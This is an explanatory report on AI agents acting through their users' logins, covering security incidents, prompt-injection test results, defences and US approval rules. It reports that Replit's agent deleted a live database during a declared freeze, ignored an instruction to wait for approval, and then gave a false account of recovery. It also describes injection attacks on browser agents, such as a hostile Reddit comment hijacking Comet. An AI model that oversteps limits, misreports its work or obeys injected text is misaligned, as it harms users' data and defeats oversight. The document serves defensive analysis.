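| 29% of employees have used unapproved agents for work | More than 1,700 data-security professionals | Mid-2025 | Microsoft |

The two ratios depend heavily on definitions. Entro counted identities in company systems, while CyberArk relied on what security managers reported. Both totals consist largely of ordinary scripts, servers and cloud services, so neither measures how many agents a company has.

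Microsoft's 29% is the closest figure to a rate of unapproved use, but it comes from a survey of people who protect data, who can't easily count connections that their colleagues hide from them. An anonymous survey of employees might well find a higher rate. The surveys also predate many of 2026's agent products, and there appears to be no independent count from later in the year that is based on company systems.

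The figures on poor record-keeping are more believable, despite who paid for them, because security managers have little reason to deny having an inventory. If anything, respondents may have described outdated lists as current.

### Bans, discipline and the employment contract

Some companies have banned particular agents. In February 2026, *Wired* reported that an executive at Meta had told his team to keep OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, off their work laptops or risk losing their jobs. South Korean newspapers reported that the internet companies Naver, Kakao and Karrot had also restricted it. In December 2025, the research firm Gartner had advised companies to block all AI browsers for now. Such bans are easiest to justify when a product is new and unexamined, but they need regular updating because employees can switch to a similar product that isn't banned.

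A company that wants to enforce a ban also needs to word it precisely. Many security policies forbid employees to share passwords or install unapproved software, but an employee who clicks "allow" on an OAuth screen does neither. A clearer policy would cover connecting any agent, installing one, or giving one a credential. It would also list the products that staff may use and explain how to request another.

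The consequences for the employee depend on where she works. In every US state except Montana, employment is normally "at will", so a company can dismiss her for breaking the policy, or for no reason, as long as it doesn't break another law such as the ban on discrimination. A union agreement may require good cause. In Britain, employees who have worked for an employer for two years (six months from January 2027) can challenge an unfair dismissal. The employer would need a fair reason and a fair procedure, and a tribunal would probably ask whether she knew the rule and how the company had treated others who broke it. The employer would have trouble presenting her automated reports as gross misconduct if her manager had recently praised them.

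She may also breach her contract, even if the policy never mentions agents. Employment contracts usually require staff to keep company information confidential, and an unapproved agent may send customer records to a vendor that has no agreement with the company. Employers seldom sue ordinary employees for damages over careless mistakes, because the loss may be hard to prove and the employee can rarely pay it. She is more likely to be fired. Under *Van Buren*, breaking the policy doesn't by itself count as hacking.

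These cases are hard to prove when an agent uses an employee's login. If a message went out from her account, she and the company may both be unable to show whether she or the agent sent it. Monitoring software on her computer could settle the question, but employers can't always introduce it freely. In Germany, for example, a works council, which represents the staff, must normally agree before a company introduces technology that can monitor their behaviour.

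The policy binds the employee but not anyone outside the company. If she is allowed to buy supplies and an unapproved agent orders some through her account, the company can discipline her but will probably still have to pay the supplier.

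## What goes wrong when an agent can do whatever its user can do?

An agent with its user's full access can be tricked, make a damaging mistake, or have its credential stolen. All three have happened since the summer of 2025. Newer models are much harder to trick in their makers' tests, but independent researchers still get past the defences of many agents. The most dependable protection is to limit what the agent can reach, but nearly every limit makes the agent less useful.

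### The compiler that overwrote the bills

Security engineers call a program a confused deputy when an outsider gets it to use its legitimate authority on the outsider's behalf. The term comes from Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*, which describes an incident about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that rented out time on its computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can execute, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also recorded statistics about its use in a system directory, so Tymshare had given it permission to write there. The same directory held the company's billing records. One customer named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

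The compiler had authority from both Tymshare and the customer but could not indicate which it was using. Hardy rejected the obvious repairs. Banning writes to the billing file would have left the directory's other sensitive files exposed, while banning writes to the whole directory would have blocked people who had good reason to write there. Tymshare added a command that let a program choose between its two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two.

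Hardy's solution was the capability, a reference that identifies a file and carries permission to use it. The customer would give the compiler a capability for her own output file. She would have no capability for the billing file, so she could not give the compiler one.

*Security Like It's 1977* (2026), a blog post by the security company Semgrep, applies Hardy's problem to AI agents. Suppose the office worker asks her browser's agent to summarise a product page while she is logged in to her email and her company's bank. Whoever wrote the page can't read her messages or move the company's money, but the agent may be able to do both. Anyone who can influence the agent's next step can therefore use her access.

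Agents are easier to confuse than the compiler was. The customer could mislead the compiler only through a file name, but any sentence on a page might mislead a language model, because the model receives the page and the user's request as the same kind of text. Capabilities also help less when the task needs broad access. An agent that answers a week's email has to read messages from strangers and send replies, so it could send a private document to the wrong person even if it had access to nothing but email.

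### Comet and a stranger's comment

Brave, which makes a rival browser, found this weakness in Perplexity's Comet in July 2025. Chaikin and Kaul Sahib report in *Agentic Browser Security* that when a user asked for a summary of a page, Comet passed part of the page to its model without distinguishing it from the user's request. In their demonstration, the user asked for a summary of a Reddit discussion, and a stranger's comment in it led the agent to reveal enough for an outsider to take over the user's Perplexity account. The attack relied on the agent's access to the user's email, which the summary didn't require.

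Browsers have long stopped one website from reading another's data, but that protection didn't help here because the agent moved between sites as the user, who is allowed to open all of them.

Brave reported the flaw on 25 July. Perplexity released a fix within two days, but Brave found it incomplete. By 13 August the problem appeared to be solved. Brave published its findings on 20 August, then discovered that Perplexity still hadn't fully fixed the flaw. The attack was a demonstration by researchers, and Brave reported no victims.

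In October, Brave's *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots* (2025) disclosed more such flaws in Comet and in another AI browser, Fellou. In *Prompt injections in agentic browsers*, Kaul Sahib describes the risk as industry-wide and adds that OpenAI adopted several of Brave's recommendations in its Atlas browser. Brave had a commercial interest in the subject because it was developing its own agent, but Perplexity acknowledged the original flaw.

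Anthropic says browser agents are especially exposed because every page, advertisement and embedded document they load may contain hostile instructions, and because they can do many things an attacker would find useful, such as filling in forms and downloading files.

### Replit's agent deletes a live database

An agent can also do serious damage when nobody is attacking it. In July 2025 the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing a coding agent from Replit, a company whose customers build applications by describing them. He had declared a "code and action freeze", which was supposed to prevent changes to the live system. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted the live database anyway, erasing data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies.

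The agent then told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data, but he recovered it himself. According to the technology news site The Stack, Replit's documentation described a rollback function that also reversed database changes.

When he questioned the agent, it said it had panicked and ignored an instruction to wait for human approval. That is weak evidence of the cause, because a language model can produce a plausible but false explanation of its behaviour, and this agent had just been wrong about the rollback. A better explanation for the damage is that the agent could still change the live database during the freeze.

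Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that the company would automatically separate test databases from live ones, improve its rollback system and add a planning-only mode for the agent. Separating the databases is probably the most valuable change, because it protects live data even if the agent ignores every instruction.

### The theft of Drift's tokens

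Someone who steals an agent's credential can use its access without having to deceive the agent. Salesloft, a sales-software company, offered an AI chat agent called Drift, which customers connected to Salesforce and other services through OAuth. Intruders got into Salesloft's development platform between March and June 2025 and stole the tokens for these connections, according to *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*, a client note from the law firm McDermott.

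From 8 to 18 August the thieves used the tokens to export large amounts of data from companies' Salesforce accounts. They then searched the data for passwords and keys to other systems, according to *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, a report from Google's security researchers (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025). The Hacker News (2025) reported that Google knew of more than 700 organisations that might be affected.

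Salesforce's software was designed to accept valid tokens, so the thieves did not need to exploit a flaw in it. On 20 August Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled all of Drift's tokens. Salesloft's notice that day asked customers to reconnect Drift to Salesforce but, as Krebs on Security (2025) points out, did not mention the stolen tokens. Google's researchers later found that the thieves had also opened email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts, and on 28 August they advised customers to treat every token connected to Drift as compromised.

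Drift's AI played no apparent part in the theft, and a calendar program with the same tokens would have been just as vulnerable. But agents become more useful as their users connect more services to them, so a vendor that holds the tokens is an increasingly attractive target. A customer can protect its own credentials perfectly and still lose data if someone steals the vendor's tokens.

### Binance and its own AI tool

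The thieves who took about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in October 2026 used stolen credentials and misused a company's AI tool. *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* (Muncaster, 2026) summarises Binance's account. In June an engineer on the team that runs Binance's wallets clicked on a malicious search advertisement and downloaded a tampered developer tool. Binance noticed, replaced his computer and changed his credentials, but the attackers had already learned what work he and his colleagues did.

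In September the attackers approached a second engineer with a fake job offer. He used his work computer to download a coding assignment that contained malware. On 20 October the attackers used that computer and an internal AI tool to take over the machines of two employees who worked on the wallets, including the engineer they had first targeted in June. That engineer's new machine held a token for deploying programs on Binance's servers. On 29 October the attackers used the token to launch a malicious script, and within four minutes five wallets had sent them 233 million units of the currency XRP. They took other currencies as well.

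*Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that companies and investigators had frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion by 3 November. Binance promised to cover customers' losses. The FBI blamed a North Korean group, and North Korea denied it.

24/7 Wall St.'s *Binance's $6.3 Billion Hack* (2026) quotes the response of Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, that AI is making hacking "so much easier now". *North Korean hackers used AI in crypto heists record $6bn Binance theft* (Constantin, 2026) cites security experts who also believe that North Korean hackers use AI to research targets and deceive people. Ori Segal, who runs a security company, disagrees about how much AI mattered in this case. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, he argues that the only new element was the attackers' use of the victim's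 AI. He says the fake recruiter, the malware, the reused credentials and the overly broad deployment permission were all familiar, and that "none of it required a model".

Both could be right, since the attackers may have used AI for work they could have done without it. But Segal's point is more useful to other companies, because they can limit what their own tools can access but not what attackers use. EconoTimes' *Binance Tightens Employee Access After This Year’s AI Push* (2026) reports that Binance's co-chief executive, He Yi, later acknowledged that the company had loosened some employees' permissions during its AI push. According to the Ukrainian outlet InternetUA's *Binance пов’язала злам на $6,3 млрд із надмірними дозволами для ШІ* (2026), she also linked the theft to overly broad access granted while introducing AI tools, though the final technical cause was still unknown.

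It is also unclear whether the attackers tricked the AI tool's model or used the tool's access directly. Either way, the tool was a confused deputy in Hardy's sense if it could reach computers that the second engineer's own account couldn't.

### How often do attacks succeed?

Anthropic publishes how often prompt injection attacks succeed in its system cards, the documents that accompany its models. VentureBeat reports the rates for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, and The Decoder reports them for two later models. Gray Swan, named in the table, is a security company that runs its own test on different kinds of agents.

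| Model | Test | Attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Restricted coding environment, without added safeguards | 200 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, without added safeguards | 1 | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The same | 200 | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan's general test | 15 | 5.5% |
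| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's general test | 15 | 2.0% |

The number of attempts matters because an attacker can usually try again. If each attempt on the graphical interface had an independent 17.8% chance of success, at least one of ten attempts would succeed about 86% of the time. The actual success rate was still below 79% after 200 attempts, so some test cases must have been much harder to break than others. The agent can therefore be easy to mislead on a few tasks without the average showing it.

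Opus 5 also did well in the browser, where no attack succeeded in 129 scenarios. Anthropic says the model improved more over Opus 4.8 on prompt injection than in any other area of agent safety. This is progress, but 129 scenarios are too few to establish that the rate is zero. Even if they were a fair sample of real attacks, a true rate of about 2% would produce no successes in about one in 14 tests of this size. A much lower rate can still matter when many agents are exposed. If 100,000 agents read a hostile page and one in a thousand obeys it, the attacker gains access to 100 accounts.

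Independent results can be far worse. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) report that attacks succeeded against defended agents about 92% of the time on 360 test pages based on ten websites. The outcome depends on the model, its safeguards and how hard the attacker tries, so this result doesn't contradict Anthropic's figures, but a buyer can't assume one vendor's low rate applies to another product.

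An attack can also stop an agent from completing its task without achieving anything for the attacker. *AdvSim2Real* (2026) measured this in a simulated web, where a trained adversary could try to plant instructions in the pages. Across three versions of the adversary, agents completed 73% to 76% of tasks when the adversary made no attempt and only 41% to 54% when it did. Training the agent against such adversaries raised its completion rate under attack from about 42% to about 49%.

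There are few comparable figures on how much more damage agents do when they have more access than a task needs. Binance's admission is some evidence, but it is one company's account of one theft.

### What the defences cost

Some defences are meant to stop the model from being fooled. Chaikin and Kaul Sahib recommend that a browser separate the user's request from the page's text and independently check each proposed action against the request. Both measures reduce the risk, with little downside for the user beyond some delay and an occasional wrongly blocked action. But they still depend partly on a model's judgement, which sometimes fails.

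Other defences limit the damage when it does fail. *사상 최대 8조4000억 무단 인출, AI 사용했을까* (Lee, 2026), a South Korean lawyer's column on the Binance theft, recommends restricting which data an agent can reach and where it can send that data, because telling the agent to ignore outside instructions isn't enough. An agent that summarises documents, for example, doesn't need access to every customer's records or permission to send files anywhere.

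The simplest restriction is to keep the agent logged out, which is how OpenAI's cloud browser starts. A hostile page can't make a logged-out agent open the user's email, but it may still distort the agent's answer, for example by making an overpriced lamp look like a bargain. Staying logged out also makes the agent much less useful. It can compare prices and read reviews, but it can't check an order or claim the office worker's refund.

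Granting permission site by site is less disruptive. A user could let the agent use the supplier's site but not her email or bank. This would have stopped the attack Brave demonstrated, because summarising a Reddit discussion didn't require access to email. The restriction gets in the way when a task involves several sites, such as tracking a parcel with a number sent by email. It also can't separate safe text from hostile text within a permitted site. If the user lets the agent into her mailbox, it will read text from anyone who knows her address.

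A separate account with few privileges protects against mistakes as well as attacks. If Replit's agent had been able to log in only to a test copy of Lemkin's database, it could not have deleted the live one. Lee suggests separating the right to read from the right to change, and the right to draft from the right to send. An agent that can only draft saves less time, because the user has to check and send everything herself. Someone also has to create the separate account and share the right data with it. Many consumer services don't offer limited accounts. Bank customers, for instance, often can't create a second login that only shows the balance.

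Short-lived tokens limit how long a thief can use them. In the Drift case the thieves also took refresh tokens, so a one-hour limit on access tokens alone would have achieved little. If the refresh tokens had expired after 30 days, any stolen by the end of June would have been useless by 8 August. But every customer would have had to reconnect Drift each month, and an agent whose access expired overnight would stop until someone renewed it. Short lifetimes offer almost no protection against prompt injection, because the agent has a valid token when it reads the hostile page.

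The most ambitious designs keep untrusted text from choosing the agent's actions. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), by Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich, proposes one called CaMeL. One model receives only the user's request and writes the steps as a short program. A second model reads the emails and web pages but can't use any tools, so it can only return information, such as a date or an address. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each piece of information came from, and blocks uses that break the rules. For example, if an address came from a stranger's email, the software can refuse to send a confidential file to it. This adapts Hardy's idea of capabilities to data.

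In a standard test of office, banking and travel tasks, CaMeL completed 77% with its security guarantees in force, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. The loss is modest, but someone has to write the rules, and the design handles some requests poorly. If a user tells her agent to "do what the landlord's email asks", the right action depends on what the email says. On an unfamiliar website, the agent often can't plan its clicks until it has seen the page. A hostile page can also supply a false price without changing any of the planned steps.

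### People with the same access are fooled too

Defenders of agents can fairly reply that people also delete databases by accident and fall for tricks. At Binance, the attackers deceived two engineers before they used the AI tool. InternetUA reports that after the theft, seven employees failed a simulated attack that used phishing and similar tricks. An agent shouldn't have to be perfect to be worth using, and on some tasks a well-defended one may already be harder to fool than a tired employee. The published success rates don't show whether this is true, because the tests did not put people with the same access through the same attacks.

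Agents also have some advantages over human employees. A vendor that finds a weakness in an agent can correct it in every copy, while a company has to train its employees one by one. Segal points out that an employee who ran malware during a secret job interview has a reason to keep quiet about it. An agent has no such reason, and its software can record everything it does.

Copies of a model share its weaknesses, and an agent can do a lot of damage before anyone notices. Companies limit a new clerk's access and spending on the assumption that she works at human speed and would find it strange if a product page included an instruction to check her email.

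Giving an agent the clerk's login adds a second user whom an attacker can fool, because the clerk still has her password and can still fall for a fake message. The company may accept the added risk if the agent saves enough work, but it can reduce that risk by giving the agent less access than the clerk has.

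## Which formal approvals does a valid login satisfy, and which does it not?

A valid login satisfies an approval that requires only a credential. If the approval depends on a particular person, the act or the software in use, an agent with a borrowed login may be able to act in the system without having the approval. US rules on court filings, prescriptions, factory records and patient data dealt with shared credentials long before AI agents existed, and they differ sharply. Some courts let lawyers share a filing login with their staff, while a doctor who shares the credentials for signing opioid prescriptions can lose the right to prescribe opioids.

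### What an approval can check

| What the approval checks | Example | Effect of a borrowed login |
|---|---|---|
| Possession of a credential | A news site admits any browser with a subscriber's cookie | Satisfies the check |
| The identity of a person | A quality manager must sign off each batch of medicine | Puts her name on the record, whether or not she looked |
| The act | Payments above $10,000 need a second signature | Satisfies the check only if someone or something applies it to each payment |
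| The tool | A hospital reviews software before staff may use it on patient data | None, because the login contains no information about the software |

In practice, an online identity check is a credential check combined with a rule that only one person may use the credential. Letting an agent use it breaks the rule, but the credential still passes the check. Designers can make this kind of sharing harder by requiring a fingerprint or a code from a separate device.

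Approvals of acts and tools have to be enforced separately from the login. A payment system that rejects payments above $10,000 will also reject them when an agent submits them, but a limit that appears only in the staff handbook won't stop an agent that has never received the handbook. A hospital's software review has no effect on an agent in a nurse's browser unless the hospital also blocks software it hasn't reviewed.

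### Filing papers in court

Lawyers in US federal courts file most papers through a website. The current rule on signing those papers, Rule 5(d)(3)(C), appears in the US Supreme Court's *Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure* (2018) and took effect that December. A filing counts as a person's signature if it is "made through a person's electronic-filing account and authorized by that person" and has the person's name on a signature block. The court's filing system can confirm which account made the filing, but not whether the account holder authorized it.

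Some courts expressly allow lawyers to share their logins. *Only Attorneys & Pro Se Litigants May E-File*, a help page from the Northern District of California, where Amazon sued Perplexity, says only lawyers and people representing themselves may register for an account, but a paralegal or secretary may file using the lawyer's. Under the court's *Local Rule 5-1*, the lawyer "retains full responsibility" for any document filed this way. The Southern District of Indiana's *Local Rule 5-7* forbids anyone to knowingly let a person other than the filer's "authorized agent" use the login.

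An agent in a lawyer's browser could log in, find the case, upload a brief and submit it. If the lawyer has read the brief and told the agent to file it, she appears to meet Rule 5, because the filing was made through her account, with her authorization and under her name. The local rules are harder to apply to an agent. California's lets "another person" use the login, and software is not a person. She could reply that she filed the brief herself using a tool, which is how contract law treats a shopping agent. A judge would probably care more about whether she had approved the brief.

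Suppose instead that she tells the agent on Monday to "deal with the deadlines in this case", and on Friday it writes and files a motion she has never seen. Her instruction might count as authorization. But under Rule 11, her signature also certifies that she has made a reasonable inquiry into the facts and the law, which is hard to do for a motion she hasn't read. If the court decides she did not authorize the motion, it is unsigned, and the court must strike it unless she promptly corrects the problem.

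The lawyer is likely to be held responsible for the motion either way. In 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a filing that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. One of the two had signed it without checking his colleague's research.

### Prescribing controlled substances

The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) has much stricter rules for electronic prescriptions of controlled substances, such as opioid painkillers. Its regulation, 21 CFR part 1311 (eCFR, *Electronic Prescriptions*), requires all four kinds of check. Doctors must log in with two factors, such as a password and a separate device (a hard token). An approved organisation must have verified their identity. They must review and sign each prescription, and the prescribing software must have passed an outside audit or certification. A prescription from software that doesn't meet the requirements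 is invalid even if the right doctor signs it.

An AI agent could open the patient's chart and fill in the drug, dose, quantity and pharmacy. The rule lets a doctor's agent enter this data, but "only the registrant may sign the prescription", meaning the doctor registered with the DEA. US drug law defines an agent as an authorized person, so the DEA presumably had a nurse or receptionist in mind. Letting software enter the data seems compatible with the rule's purpose, because the doctor still has to review every detail.

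To sign, the agent would also need her second factor. The rule requires her to keep "sole possession of the hard token" and not to let any other person use it or her password. Even if software isn't a person under that rule, the signing screen states that only the named practitioner may complete the two-factor login, which excludes an agent as clearly as a nurse. A practice can't give the agent its own signing rights either, because the software may give them only to someone with a DEA registration.

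If she gives the agent the code from her token anyway, the pharmacy will receive a prescription that looks properly signed. She may lose her registration, and she is responsible if the prescription breaks the law, even if the agent chose the dose.

The rule makes it hard to approve prescriptions in bulk. A doctor may sign several for one patient with a single login, but only after marking each one as ready while its details are on the screen. Changing the required details after she has signed cancels the prescription. The software must also send her a monthly log of her prescriptions, and she must report any she didn't sign within one business day of discovering them. That log would list an agent's prescriptions under her name, so she would have to recognise the ones she hadn't written.

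The audit covers the prescribing software but not a browser agent that operates it. The doctor's review is the main protection against a wrong dose that the agent enters.

### Signing drug and device records

The Food and Drug Administration's rules for electronic records and signatures, 21 CFR part 11, cover records that the agency requires from makers of drugs and medical devices, among others. Before a factory ships a batch of tablets, for example, its quality manager signs a record of the test results. Under part 11, each electronic signature must be "unique to one individual", and signatures that don't use biometrics must "be used only by their genuine owners".

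An agent could collect the test results, compare them with the permitted ranges and draft the record. It could often sign the record too, because part 11 accepts a user name and password, and a browser can store both. To prevent misuse, the rules require that using another person's signature take at least two people working together. For example, a colleague might need an administrator to reset the manager's password. But if the manager's own browser fills in the password for her agent, the agent can use her signature without a second person's help.

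A signed record must also state what the signature means, such as review or approval. If the agent signs for a batch the manager hasn't reviewed, the record falsely states that she has. Part 11 requires companies to have written policies that hold people accountable for actions under their signatures, so she would answer to her employer. The FDA can send the company a warning letter and refuse to rely on the data.

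In its 2018 guidance on data integrity, the FDA objected to shared logins in drug manufacturing because they don't identify a unique individual. It allowed shared accounts that can only view data, but not for tasks such as a second person's review. A company could apply the same division to agents by having an agent read results through a restricted account and prepare a draft, which a manager would then check and sign herself.

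### Opening patient records

The security rule of HIPAA, the main US health-privacy law, requires hospitals, clinics and health insurers to control access to electronic patient records. Under 45 CFR 164.312, they must "assign a unique name and/or number for identifying and tracking user identity", verify that people or organisations seeking access are who they claim to be, and record activity in their systems.

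Suppose a nurse asks her browser's agent to list the patients who are overdue for a blood test. The agent opens 300 charts in ten minutes, and the hospital's log shows that the nurse opened them. If a patient later complains that someone looked at his psychiatric notes, the hospital can't tell from the log whether the nurse read them or the agent opened them while looking for a test date.

The security rule doesn't mention AI agents, and its definition of a user as a person or entity with authorized access describes software poorly. The hospital could argue that it has given the nurse a unique number and that the agent is merely her tool. But the number is supposed to track who opened a record, and it does this badly if she and the agent share it. A separate account for the agent, linked to the nurse, would avoid this problem.

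The nurse's login also doesn't count as approval of the vendor. If the charts go to an AI company's servers, that company is handling patient data for the hospital, and HIPAA requires a contract between them called a business associate agreement. The nurse can't replace it by accepting the company's consumer terms. The hospital would have to answer to the US health department for the missing contract, and it must also discipline staff who break its privacy policies.

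### A $9,000 invoice

An accounts-payable clerk is allowed to release company payments of up to $10,000 without anyone else's approval. She has told her browser's agent to handle invoices as they arrive. When a $9,000 bill for packaging comes in by email, the agent opens the accounts system under her login, enters the supplier's name, the amount and the bank details, and releases the payment.

The system checks that the session is valid, that the clerk's account may release payments and that $9,000 is below the limit. The bill passes all three. The limit is an approval of the act, and it works because the system enforces it. If the bill had been for $12,000, the system would have stopped the agent just as it would have stopped the clerk.

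But the company set the limit at $10,000 because it trusted the clerk to check other things, such as whether the packaging had arrived and whether the bank account belonged to the supplier. The agent may have checked these too, but the company had not decided that it was good enough to do so alone. The limit also applies to each bill separately, so an agent that accepted 12 forged bills of $9,000 overnight could pay out $108,000.

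Many companies already pay some bills without human review. Their accounts software compares the invoice with the purchase order and the delivery record, and pays if all three match. The clerk's agent may be doing much the same thing. The difference is that the finance department approved the accounts software as well as the amount. It chose and tested the software, and decided how large a mismatch to allow.

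Now suppose the company requires two approvers for every payment. The agent enters the bill and approves it as the clerk. The system won't accept a second approval from the same account, so the bill waits for her supervisor. He notices that the bank account is new, phones the supplier and learns that the bill is forged. The clerk's login satisfied one of the two approvals, and requiring the other from a different account prevented the payment.

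Two approvals can still fail if the payment changes afterwards. Blackburn and colleagues give as examples a payment file that doesn't match what the approvers saw on screen, and a recipient's account that changes after the invoice is approved. Both problems can occur without an AI, but an agent that reads the clerk's email might act on a message with "corrected" bank details an hour after the supervisor has approved the old ones. The accounts system can prevent this by cancelling both approvals whenever someone edits the bill, as prescribing software must when someone edits a signed prescription.

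The supervisor then connects an agent too and tells it to clear his approval queue. At 2:14 a.m. the clerk's agent enters and approves the next bill. At 2:15 the supervisor's agent opens it, finds that the details match the attached PDF, and approves it. The company's records look the same as they would if two employees had read the bill:

| Rule | Who uses an agent | Names on the approval record | People who examined the bill |
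|---|---|---|---|
| One approver | Nobody | Clerk | 1 |
| One approver | Clerk | Clerk | 0 |
| Two approvers | Clerk | Clerk and supervisor | 1 |
| Two approvers | Both | Clerk and supervisor | 0 |

Even without a human reader, two checks could be better than one if they were independent. The chance that a forged bill gets through is:

**P(both miss it) = P(the first misses it) × P(the second misses it, given that the first did)**

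Suppose each approver would miss one forged bill in ten. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that both miss it is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. But if two agents run on the same model and read the same PDF, their mistakes are not independent. If the second misses nine in ten of the forgeries that the first missed, the chance that both miss a forged bill is 0.1 × 0.9, or 9%, barely better than the 10% for a single approver.

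Using a different model for the second agent would help somewhat, but giving it different evidence would probably help more. The supervisor's agent could check the bill against the company's own supplier list and delivery records without ever opening the email it came in. A well-tested pair of agents might even do better than two tired employees. But the decision to replace employees with agents belongs to the company, which in this example still believes that two people are checking its bills.

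If the money is gone, the company bears the loss unless it can recover the money from the thief, the bank or an insurer. It may discipline the clerk and the supervisor, though each could point out that the other had also approved the bill.

### Utah approves an AI to prescribe

In October 2026, Utah formally allowed an AI system to issue prescriptions itself. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) describes the pilot, which Nolla Health runs through an acne treatment app. Adult patients verify their identity, answer questions and scan their face from five angles. The app then produces a treatment plan and, if appropriate, a first prescription.

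According to the company, doctors' review will loosen in three stages:

| Stage | Patients | Review by doctors |
|---|---|---|
| One, at least four weeks | The first 100 | Two doctors independently approve every prescription before the patient gets it |
| Two, at least eight weeks | Up to 500 | The AI prescribes directly, and a doctor reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly |
| Three | Later patients | A doctor reviews a 10% sample each month, and every case with a side effect or an escalation |

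To advance, the company needs the state's written approval, 95% agreement with the doctors and no serious adverse events. Seeing no such events among 100 patients would be weak evidence of safety, because there would be about a 5% chance of that even if 3% of patients had serious reactions. In stage one, doctors also approve every prescription before the patient gets it, so a lack of adverse events partly reflects their review. Their rate of agreement with the AI measures its judgement more directly.

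The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), the contract behind the pilot, relaxes certain state rules for 12 months, but only for the services in the company's proposal. Under its terms, the contract is not "an endorsement or approval" of the company's use of AI. But by signing it, the state agency that enforces medical licensing law decided that this system may issue these prescriptions under these conditions.

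Under the contract, the company's terms of service also may not exclude its liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the AI's output. Patients keep the right to sue under any law that the contract doesn't expressly waive, and all other state and federal law still applies.

If a Utah doctor instead lent an agent her login to ordinary prescribing software, a pharmacy might receive a prescription for the same cream. Acne medicines aren't controlled substances, so the DEA's signing rules wouldn't stop her. The prescription would be in her name, but nobody would have set safety targets for the agent or limited it to acne, and the state wouldn't know the agent existed.

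Utah's process has also caused disagreement over who should be involved in such approvals. In January 2026 the state let another company, Doctronic, use AI to renew existing prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained in an April letter that it had learned of that agreement only afterwards. Eleven of its 14 members signed the letter, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* says the office can't grant such an agreement without the agency that regulates the industry. For Doctronic, that agency was the licensing division.

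### Does clicking "allow" count as approval?

Many agents ask for confirmation before they act. A click on "allow" is a formal approval only if the user has the authority to decide. A shopper can approve a purchase with her own money, and a clerk can approve a bill within her limit. Neither can approve the agent on behalf of a website, an employer's security department or a medical regulator. The click is also a poor approval if the user hasn't read what she is allowing.

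Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands are probably safe, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. But many users have set it up to skip most of these requests. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off. Nearly half of command-line users have written standing permissions for shell commands (text instructions to the computer), and most of those permissions are broad enough to allow practically any command.

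Anthropic also ran an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks without knowing the experiment's purpose. Partway through, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Anthropic's automated checker, a separate AI system that reviews each command, blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests.

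Anthropic was using these results to justify replacing approval requests with its checker. The testers also had no projects of their own to lose, and people may be more careful with their own files. Low stakes explain the decline over a session less well, since the stakes were just as low at the start. In real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, Anthropic found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the checker. Part of that gap may come from differences between the users who chose each mode.

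The same users pay more attention to larger questions. When Claude Code presents a plan for a whole task, they reject it 39% of the time. The clerk might click through ten requests to open pages and fill in boxes, but stop at a request to send $9,000 to a bank account the company has never used.

Experienced users also supervise differently. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was above 40%. Over roughly the same range of experience, interruptions rose from 5% of the agent's turns to about 9%. Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. The security newsletter Resilient Cyber, in *The Human in the Loop Illusion*, considers these changes in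 behaviour more important than the overall approval rate.

Watching an agent works well for code, because a programmer can usually undo a bad edit, but less well for a payment, which may be gone before the clerk can react. Only 0.8% of the agent actions in a separate part of the study appeared to be irreversible, and software engineering accounted for nearly half of all the actions. Claude classified the actions, and the data covers only Anthropic's customers. The findings may therefore be weak evidence about clerks or nurses.

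In August 2026, Anthropic made the automated checker the default for new Claude Code sessions on several individual and team plans. In October it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. The checker blocks commands that look destructive or irreversible, or that reach outside the user's systems. The user is no longer asked to approve each step, but Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

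A company that wants a person to approve every payment can't rely on the agent to ask for approval, because the vendor may change that default or the employee may turn the requests off. The accounts system has to require the approval, preferably through something the agent can't operate, such as a fingerprint reader.

### Assistants have always borrowed logins

One view is that an AI agent is just another assistant and needs no separate approval. Managers were giving secretaries their passwords long before AI agents existed. The secretary answered emails and booked flights, the records showed the manager's name, and the manager took responsibility for the result. *Local Rule 5-1* supports this view because it lets a lawyer's staff file under the lawyer's name and holds the lawyer responsible, even though the court takes signatures seriously.

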